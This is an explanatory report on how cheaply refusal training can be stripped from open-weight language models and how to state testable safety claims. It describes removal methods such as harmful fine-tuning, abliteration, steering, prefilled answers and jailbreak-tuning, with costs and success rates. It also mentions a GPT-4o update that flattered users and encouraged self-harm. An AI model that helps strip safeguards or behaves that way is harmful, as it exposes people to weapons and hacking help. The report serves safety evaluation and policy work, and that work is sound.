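# Which AI safety claims stay credible when safety training can be stripped cheaply

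## What safety training does and how it is removed

Large language models are programs that generate text and code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and often cite those refusals when they argue that a model is safe to release. But anyone who can retrain a model, or edit the numbers that make it up, can usually remove the refusals and keep nearly everything else. How much of the safety claim still holds then depends on how developers built the refusals into the model and who can access which parts of it.

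A model's weights are numbers that set the strengths of the connections in a very large network. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep them on their own or a provider's servers and let customers send requests, which makes the model "hosted".

### Pretraining and refusal training

Developers set the weights in two main stages. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, as exposure to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has learned a broad range of information but has not been trained on which requests to refuse. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the base model by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs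 that people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Refusal training applies these techniques to harmful requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls it the industry's predominant way of reducing misuse.

The evidence suggests that refusal training mostly does not remove the dangerous knowledge a model learned in pretraining. Post-training as a whole does more than shape behavior, and it now accounts for a growing share of what models can do, especially in mathematics and coding.

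Some of that evidence comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared the internal activity of base models with that of their post-trained versions. To find where a model stores a fact, the researchers ran the model on a true statement and a false one, copied pieces of internal activity from the first run into the second, and noted which pieces changed the model's output from false to true. For the Llama-3.1-8B family, the resulting maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher across seven sets of statements. The internal pattern linked to refusal, however, differed between the two versions. The statements covered innocuous facts about cities, number sizes and translations, so applying the result to weapons chemistry is an extrapolation.

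Refusal training can change surprisingly little in a model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two model families, Llama-2 and Gemma, on 330 harmful instructions. The safety-trained Llama model opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base models, which had no safety training, to begin their replies with a stock apology reduced harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned in pretraining that a text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. Refusal training can therefore succeed by adjusting the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. In a token-by-token comparison, most of the difference between the safety-trained and base models was in those first few tokens.

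The training process encourages the shortcut. People who write example answers do not naturally write ones that start to comply and then stop. Under reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what comes after one.

Those models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a different kind of safety training, still treats shallow alignment as a known condition of current models. Newer work complicates that diagnosis. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of eight to nine billion weights to refuse, each by three methods, and found that the method affects how the model computes a refusal. In two of the three models, training on written-out reasoning spread the refusal signal gradually through the network, while the other methods produced a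 peak in the middle layers. A method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers cut successful attacks on Gemma from 59.1% to 3.4% on one test, but the resulting model also refused 31.6% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious. No method managed to spread refusals through the network, preserve other abilities and allow correction by small edits together.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that studies of selected models fit the view that post-training alters refusals more readily than knowledge, but do not show that post-training affects only style.

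### Capability and disposition

A model's capability is what it can do, and its disposition is what it will do when asked. Developers often call disposition "propensity", as in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for separate assessments of a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them.

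In practice, a model's hazardous knowledge is a poor guide to how well it resists misuse. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) examined twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics. It measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, resistance with an automated adversary that kept pressing over several turns, and the practical usefulness of any harmful content the models produced. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and when the more resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose within every model family, while resistance changed in different directions. The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, too low for any one to substitute for another. An automated judge scored the answers more generously than human experts did, so the rankings are more trustworthy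 than the absolute scores.

In a safety claim, a model's refusal is evidence of how the model is disposed to behave, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

*HARC* (2026) reports that in some layers of the models it studied, the internal signal for "this request is harmful" points in a different direction from the signal for "refuse". It hypothesises that some successful jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round refusals) suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. If so, a model can detect that a request is harmful and still answer it, so evidence that a model detects harmful requests is weak evidence that it will keep refusing them.

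### Safeguards inside and around the model

Inner safeguards shape the model's weights, so copying the weights copies their effects too. They include refusal training, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge. Outer safeguards are separate software and procedures around the model. They include filters that block harmful requests or replies, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks on customers, and the provider's power to close an account or withdraw a model.

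Whoever runs the servers controls the outer layer. A customer of a hosted model may get past a filter but cannot turn it off, while someone running a private copy can leave it out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this step trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer also cannot centrally monitor private copies or recall them. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found in April 2025 that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

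Removing an inner safeguard requires the ability to change the model's weights or its internal activity while it runs. The developer always has this ability, as does anyone with a copy of the model, and customers of a fine-tuning service have a limited form of it.

Testers can easily confuse the model's own refusals with blocking by the provider's software. Jin and colleagues separated written refusals by the model from requests that the surrounding service silently dropped, and reported silent-drop rates as high as 78.6%. An outsider who counted those drops as refusals would attribute to the model caution that came from the provider's software and would be missing from a bare copy of the weights.

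### How tampering works

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tampering, which changes a model's weights or internal activity, from ordinary attacks, which change only what the user types. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, similarly divides tampering methods into fine-tuning attacks on the weights and attacks on internal representations.

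Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. If the examples show compliance with harmful requests, the model becomes more likely to comply. Qi, Panda and colleagues tracked this process step by step with 100 examples. A few updates removed most refusals, and the largest changes were in the opening tokens of the response, where refusal training had also acted. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a business that adapts a model for customer service may damage its safeguards by accident.

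A second family of methods edits the weights directly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Each had a single direction in its internal activity that tracked refusal. Suppressing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and amplifying it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. A small permanent change to the weights had the same effect as suppressing the direction while the model ran, with little damage to other abilities. This kind of edit is now known as abliteration. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges the single-direction account, which may well prove too simple, but the edit still works as long as suppressing that direction removes enough of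 the refusal.

Steering changes a model's internal activations each time it runs, without changing its weights. It requires control of the running model, which someone with the weights has but an ordinary customer does not.

Writing the start of the model's answer for it is closely related to steering. It exploits the same weakness, though it is not strictly tampering because the weights stay unchanged. As Qi, Panda and colleagues supplied more opening words of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over half. Anyone running a private copy of a model can do this. On a hosted model, it depends on whether the provider offers the feature, as Anthropic did for its Claude models in 2024.

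All of these methods can work without teaching the model anything new. Abliteration is the clearest case because it uses no examples of harmful answers and no further training, so anything the edited model explains about a dangerous subject must come from what it had already learned. The same is true when the method is fine-tuning on harmless data or supplying an opening phrase of a few words.

For fine-tuning on harmful examples the argument needs a measure of how much the examples contribute. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer one. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. C(T_δ | θ) is the same length when the program may also use a model's weights θ. The information that the weights hold about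 the task is the difference:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, but the size of any working program, counting its training data or adjusted weights, is an upper limit on C(T_δ | θ). In their experiments, additions as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough to make a model perform strongly on some tasks. When an addition that small brings out a skill that would take an enormous program to write from scratch, nearly all of the skill was already in the weights.

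The tasks were school mathematics, translation and following instructions, none of them hazardous. Critics of the broader hypothesis also rightly note that performance on many tasks keeps improving with a great deal of further training, which would be odd if the ability were already there. The definition allows for this because the answer depends on δ, so a tiny change may be enough for a basic level of skill while an expert level needs far more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that base models sometimes needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach performance that post-trained models reached with programs several orders of magnitude shorter. Someone who tampers with a finished model therefore benefits from the work its developer has already done to make it useful.

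Fine-tuning can also add knowledge, given enough of the right data. A dangerous answer from a heavily fine-tuned model may therefore come partly from the new examples. A developer who claims that a model lacks a capability has to consider both that the model may already have it and that fine-tuning could add it.

### Four ways to reach a model

How much of this a given person can do depends on the route by which they reach the model.

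| Route | What the person can change | Outer safeguards | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a hosted model | Prompts, and any settings the provider exposes | The provider runs them | Stays in place, though a prompt may get round it |
| Fine-tuning service | A customised version of the model, through the training examples | The provider runs them and can screen the examples | The customer's training can weaken or remove it |
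| Downloaded weights | Everything | The user can leave them out | The user can remove it |
| Stolen weights | Everything | The thief can leave them out | The thief can remove it |

A fine-tuning service falls between a hosted and an open model. The weights stay on the provider's servers, but customers can change them by supplying training examples, so a hosted model can lose its refusals without anyone stealing the weights. The provider can close this route, and OpenAI is doing so. According to a notice that a customer quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

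Stolen weights give the thief the same technical freedom as downloaded ones. A developer who hosts a model may have judged it safe because of filters and account checks, which a thief can discard, whereas a developer who publishes weights knows that strangers will modify them. The models that companies keep private are also more capable on average than those they publish. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

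The claim that a model refuses dangerous requests can therefore be true of a hosted service but soon become false of a copy of the same weights on someone else's machine. Even if refusals can be removed, a developer may have other grounds for calling the model safe. For example, the model may lack the dangerous ability, its release may add little to what people can already do, or nobody outside the company may be able to get the weights. Each of these claims needs its own evidence and could be wrong.

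## Stating a safety claim so that it can be tested

No test could disprove the claim "our model is safe", because it does not specify a harm, a version of the model or a kind of user. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) urges developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can judge by evidence and argument.

A usage policy might forbid users to carry out cyberattacks with a model, but a user who breaks this rule does not make it false. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute suggests starting by turning the rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks, and specifying which attackers the developer has in mind and what the developer is assuming. If one of those attackers succeeds even once, the safeguards fall short.

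### The parts of a testable claim

A complete claim has six parts. In the table, a vague version of each stands beside one that a tester could work with.

| Part | Vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Harmful requests" | Useful help with making a chemical weapon |
| Model version | "Our model" | Version 3.1, as released, with its filters on |
| Access route | Not stated | The developer's servers, without fine-tuning |
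| Attacker | "Bad actors" | Someone with no relevant training and under $30,000 |
| Evidence | "Extensive testing" | A described test, with the result that would have refuted the claim |
| End | Not stated | A date, or any change to the model or its filters |

A safety claim needs to specify an acceptable level of risk as well as the type of harm. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest capping the probability of catastrophe over a stated period, for example at 0.1%, and setting lower caps for worse outcomes.

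Developers often test one version of a model and release another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, therefore requires developers to state whether they tested the released version and which safeguards were active. It also recommends testing with and without safeguards. A low score with safeguards on may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. But one OpenAI model scored better on two tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities.

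Which system a tester should examine depends on how people can access the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, proposes assessing a hosted model as its provider runs it. It proposes assessing an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning.

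They also sort attackers into four tiers: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like a model developer's. Open weights blur these tiers, because once a professional team has stripped a model and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. A model developer who claims that an open-weight model is safe from unskilled attackers therefore has to account for stripped versions that skilled attackers may publish.

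Evidence can support a claim only if some other result would have counted against it. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state that result, and preferably to file it with an outside body before testing begins. In their hypothetical example, a developer agrees to raise a model's risk rating if it meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is that novices using it improve by 30 percentage points or more. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions about the model's abilities.

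Reed and colleagues also found that the form of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A developer who had promised that a new model would be "no more capable than the previous model" could have met that promise on the easier test but not on the harder one.

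Finally, a safety claim should state when it stops applying. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues limit a safety judgement to a "deployment window", which the developer can extend only after a fresh assessment, and they want auditors to revoke the judgement early if new evidence undermines it. Tse and colleagues list changes that should trigger new tests: different training data, post-training methods or architecture, new tools or agent abilities, and a different mode of release. Because a change in the mode of release is on the list, a developer who publishes the weights of a hosted model cannot carry over the old claim, even if the weights are unchanged.

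A developer cannot recall published weights when a safety claim stops being true, so it has to consider before release what attackers may be able to do later. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a forecast covering the next three to six months for any model, and also the next 12 to 24 months for a model whose weights will be public.

### Safety cases and their four kinds of argument

A safety case joins claims of this sort into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is small enough to support with evidence, and they explain why the evidence supports it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found that AI researchers sometimes skip the explanation. One published case went from test evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk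 of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber and a diamond.

- **Inability:** the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The robber is an infant. This is the missing-capability claim.
- **Control:** the system might cause the harm if left unrestricted, but measures around it prevent that. The robber is in jail.
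- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. The robber does not steal.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system safe. The head of the security service vouches for the diamond.

Trustworthiness arguments depend entirely on trained behaviour. Control arguments depend on it in part, because refusal training is often one of the control measures and a second model that monitors the first must behave reliably. Deference arguments depend on the trained behaviour of the AI advisers. Inability arguments don't depend on refusals. To test them, developers fine-tune the model to perform stand-ins for the dangerous task and check whether it still fails.

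Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite for both control and trustworthiness arguments, so neither argument covers a copy of the model that someone else holds. Inability arguments don't require secure weights, but the developer must still show that later modifications won't give the model the missing ability.

Inability arguments are also the first to weaken as AI advances. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and later ones mostly would not. That change was under way by May 2025. That month, in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked through a case for an imaginary hosted assistant. They assumed that the assistant could give dangerous help, which ruled out an inability argument, and noted that Anthropic had just activated stronger safeguards for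 its newest model.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control arguments will also fail once systems match human experts, because testers will no longer be able to think of everything a system might try. It predicts that developers will then have to rely on arguments that the system is trustworthy. Such an argument may work for a copy that nobody has altered, but it is unlikely to work once strangers have the weights, because cheap fine-tuning can make the model untrustworthy.

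One common defence of open releases is that the model adds little to what people can already do. This defence is not among the four kinds, but the definition of harm covers it, because Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues count a catastrophe against an AI system only if it would have been unlikely without that system.

Feakins and colleagues object to the whole approach on different grounds. They say that AI safety cases rest on testers finding nothing wrong just before release, whereas aircraft makers base theirs on decisions they made throughout design and development. This criticism is strongest for open-weight models, because most controls that a developer adds at release do not carry over to copies of the weights.

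### Default behaviour and security boundaries

Refusal training can serve two purposes, and a developer should make a separate claim for each. It can set the product's default behaviour for ordinary users who use the model as supplied, and it can act as a security boundary meant to stop someone determined to get past it.

Averages are a fair measure of default behaviour. A tester can put together a realistic mix of requests and count how often the model helps when it shouldn't and how often it refuses harmless requests. Both counts are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first and be useless. The measure of a security boundary is the most that a capable attacker can extract with a given amount of time and money, because one working method can be enough even if many others fail.

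Refusals can still be useful as a default even when attackers can get past them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but warns that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Refusals can therefore stop much casual misuse, such as an impulsive request from someone who wouldn't look for a copy with the safeguards removed.

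Safe default behaviour also prevents accidents. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 encouraged self-harm without anyone attacking it. Most businesses that build on open weights also want a model that behaves well with their customers. Customising a model can accidentally weaken its refusals, so these businesses have to retest even claims about default behaviour afterwards.

Then there is added effort, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues try to quantify. Their model gives the expected yearly harm R in a situation A (no assistant, an unprotected assistant or a protected one) as

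R(A) = a · D · ∫ p_A(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p_A(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The risk that the protected assistant adds is R with that assistant minus R with none. Safeguards reduce it by causing delay:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

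In this model, an attacker needs answers to r requests and would make Q of them a day. Safeguards delay the attacker by E(r), the time spent getting around them, but an attacker who persists has the same chance of success as with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards therefore help only because some attackers give up first. Its creators call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and it suits harms that take weeks of questions better than harms that take only a few questions.

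We can also use the equations to see how much of the benefit remains when weights are public. On a well-run hosted service, E(r) can keep growing, because the provider blocks accounts and fixes weaknesses as attackers find them. With a stripped copy, E(r) shrinks to the time needed to find the file and get it running, whatever the number of requests. That time may be very short for a small model. The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them. But refusals don't contribute to that barrier, which comes from the size of the model.

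### One sentence rewritten three ways

Suppose a developer announces, "Our model refuses 99% of harmful requests." The rewritten versions below use invented figures.

For a hosted model, the security claim might become:

> A person with no training in chemistry and less than $30,000 cannot get version 3.1 to give useful help with making a chemical weapon within 200 hours. This claim covers only use through our servers, with the filters on and without fine-tuning. Ten paid testers, all more skilled than such a person, each tried for 200 hours and failed; one success would have refuted the claim. The claim expires on 1 June, or earlier if we change the model or its filters, or if anyone gets such help.

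The revised claim can keep the word "refuses", but "our model" has to become "our service", because the filters do part of the refusing. A named harm replaces "harmful requests". The 99% figure belongs only in a separate claim about ordinary use, because it doesn't measure security. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

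For an open-weight model, the developer needs two claims:

> Version 3.1, run as we published it, refused 99% of the 1,000 requests in our published test. After a professional team spent $50,000 training it to comply, it gave people with no chemistry training no more useful help with making a chemical weapon than models they could already download. We will repeat the second test by 1 June, or sooner if a stronger way of modifying the model appears.

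The first claim keeps almost all of the original sentence. Anyone can check it, and it stays true because the published file does not change. But it covers only unaltered copies, and the security claim that follows does not rely on refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, and says that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The claim should therefore include the $50,000 budget, since a team with ten times as much might get a different result.

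If the weights of the hosted model are stolen, neither "refuses" nor "99%" survives, since the thief can remove the safeguards and has no ordinary users whose experience would make the default worth measuring. What the developer can offer is a claim about its computers, made before any theft, with a fallback:

> No criminal group can copy the weights of version 3.1 before 1 June. If one does, the model with its safeguards removed still cannot give useful help with making a chemical weapon.

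The evidence for the first sentence comes from security testing, which the research organisation RAND grades on a five-level scale. The second sentence is a claim that the model lacks a capability. A developer who relied on filters because the model *could* give such help already knows that this claim is false, so safety depends only on the security of the weights.

Guidance on safeguards barely covers this part of the argument. The AI Security Institute's principles leave model theft out of scope. In the example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the claim that safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own procedures and a one-line judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. A theft would make the claim false, but the developer might not notice the theft and could keep repeating the claim.

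## What it costs to remove safeguards from open weights

Published prices for removing an open-weight model's refusals run from under $200 to about $1,200. Each is an upper limit on the true cost, since a cheaper method may exist. A failed attempt doesn't set a lower limit, because it shows only that one method did not work.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

The most systematic measurements come from TamperBench, which a team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI first published in February 2026. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

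Six of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two fine-tune it on harmless passages from books, to imitate a business that accidentally weakens the model's refusals. The ninth alters the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

For each pair of model and fine-tuning method, the team tried 40 settings. They kept the most harmful result among those where the model retained at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, they might have counted a model as dangerous when it agreed to every request but could no longer answer competently.

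To measure harmfulness, they gave each tampered model a set of harmful requests and had a second AI model grade the replies by a published method, StrongREJECT. The grader records whether the model refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0), and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − r) · (s + c) / 2

A refusal scores 0 and a detailed, persuasive answer scores close to 1. The grader doesn't check whether the answer is correct, so a high score shows that the model no longer refuses and still writes fluently on the subject, but not that its answer would help anyone build a weapon.

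All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering that stayed within the 10% limit. The undefended models with seven to eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Averaged over the malicious methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only about 10% of requests. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with; Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it.

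Some form of "jailbreak-tuning", which adds jailbreak wording to the harmful training examples, gave the highest harmfulness score for 14 of the 21 models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples came close, with an average of 0.82 against 0.84, so attackers do not need the more elaborate method.

The defended model that resisted tampering best was a Llama variant trained with TAR, a method that simulates attacks during safety training. Its worst-case score was 0.12 below the undefended model's, and it still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering. But it was much less capable even before tampering, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro against about 45% for the undefended version. Only part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format.

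Another defended variant, trained with a method called CRL, kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless text but did no better against deliberate attacks. In the February version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues named this method, then labelled "Triplet", as a leading defence. In the later version, they drop that finding and conclude that such defences largely fail.

Some of the apparent resistance to tampering was a lack of ability. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the eight-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. A developer who took its lower score as a sign of durable safeguards would be wrong, and could wrongly expect a larger model to be as resistant.

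In preliminary tests, two larger models were no harder to strip of safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain concludes that current defences do not yet appear strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once someone modifies it. Sirisha Rambhatla, a co-author, adds that open-weight models remain essential to AI research and accountability.

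### Money, time and skill

TamperBench measures the effect of tampering, so the prices have to come from elsewhere. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the refusals from a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. Models have grown a great deal since then, but removal is still cheap. In April 2026, researchers published an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights. They removed its safeguards with less than $500 of computing, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

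The highest price for removing safeguards is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis of the model, puts it at about $1,200. That is very little for what the model can do. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56.

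Anyone planning to misuse GLM-5.3 may not need to spend even that much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of those tests, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in the comparison, but other evidence also suggests that some large open models are released with weak safeguards. The news site Forkast describes a preliminary assessment in which Kimi K3, released in July 2026, helped with offensive hacking "without pushback", so users would not have to pay to remove safeguards for requests like those.

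Removal can also be quick. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice published an investigation, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used freely available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. A stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The software's creator told the Financial Times that he had stripped Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

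The investigation gives examples of harmful answers, but it doesn't report refusal rates or test how much ability the models kept. It is good evidence that someone without research training can remove refusals quickly, but weaker evidence about the quality of the resulting models. Google replied that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its open models before launch.

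The price of computing leaves out skilled labour, which could cost more. But the skill required seems modest even for very large models. *White box attacks on the best open weight model* was written by someone who had been working on AI safety for little more than a month and who got Kimi K2.5 to answer a standard set of harmful test questions in detail.

These figures help in choosing what attacker budget a safety claim should assume. In the previous section's example claim for an open-weight model, a professional team had $50,000, about forty times what it cost to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3. A developer who tested against an attacker with only $100 would be assuming a smaller budget than people have already spent to remove safeguards.

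### Stripped copies in circulation

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has already altered. According to The Irish Times, the creator of the software that the Financial Times used said in May 2026 that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded those models 13 million times.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, found that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

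The two counts overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. Both can include several versions of one original model, and a single person or automated system can download the same file many times. Neither count shows how many models are capable enough to be dangerous. Many could be small models that would give poor help with anything difficult.

Some of the stripped models are large. Stokel-Walker found stripped versions of GLM-5.3 on the site, along with a version of Kimi K3.1 that its uploader advertised as unrestricted. One uploader said that a stripped GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers removed the model's restrictions themselves and found that it complied with every request in their own tests. The difference may come from the methods or the questions, but it hardly matters for a persistent user, who can rephrase a refused request.

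Sharing also lowers the cost per user. If removal costs R dollars and n people use the resulting copy, each person's share is R/n, or $1.20 for a $1,200 removal shared by a thousand users. In practice the uploader usually pays the whole amount, so the price of removal can deter only the first person.

Websites can make stripped copies harder to find. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in early October 2026 it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Other stripped versions stayed up. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone goes further. A takedown probably stops some casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that people have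 already saved or posted elsewhere.

### Lost ability

Tampering can make a model less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10% limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Random guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten options. A model this damaged would comply with harmful requests, but its answers would be of little use.

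But attackers can avoid careless tampering by trying several settings and testing the results. That was the only extra work needed to make all 21 models harmful within the limit. In their study of the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues found that abliteration often does even less damage. Thousands of stripped models are also available, so users can compare copies and drop the bad ones.

General test scores also don't reliably show whether dangerous abilities have suffered. Hossain and colleagues checked how other scores moved when MMLU-Pro fell by 10% or more. Scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following usually fell by at least 10% too. Scores on hazardous knowledge tended to fall by less, and scores on a test of biology research skills showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. A developer therefore can't assume that a stripped copy that has become worse at ordinary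 work has become equally worse at helping with a weapon, and has to test that ability directly.

When removing safeguards also damages a model's abilities, the damage probably protects best against people who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because they may follow the model's mistakes. An expert can spot and correct those mistakes. The protection disappears as soon as someone who can judge the answers recommends a copy that works.

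### Removal from the largest models

Researchers have tested safeguard removal much less thoroughly on models with a trillion weights or more. The largest models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, and this might make refusals harder to locate. A hobbyist's write-up, *Kimi-K2.5 Abliteration Research*, reports that a standard removal method failed on Kimi-K2.5 after about 55 hours of rented computing, and suggests that the method does not work on large models of this design.

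That conclusion is too broad. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) describes abliteration experiments on 24 open models and reports that standard methods could remove refusals in a single subject area from Kimi K2, an earlier trillion-weight model in the same series. The work was meant to let security professionals do authorised tasks that refusals obstruct, so it also shows that people have legitimate reasons to publish such edits. The researchers who succeeded on Kimi K2.5 itself for less than $500 used fine-tuning, a different method from the hobbyist's.

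At this scale, an attacker may pick the wrong method and waste some money. There is little public evidence for models above a trillion weights, and some of it is uploaders' descriptions of their own files. A developer of such a model could fairly say that nobody has yet measured how reliably people can remove its safeguards, but that would not show that people can't remove them.

### Hardware and hosted copies

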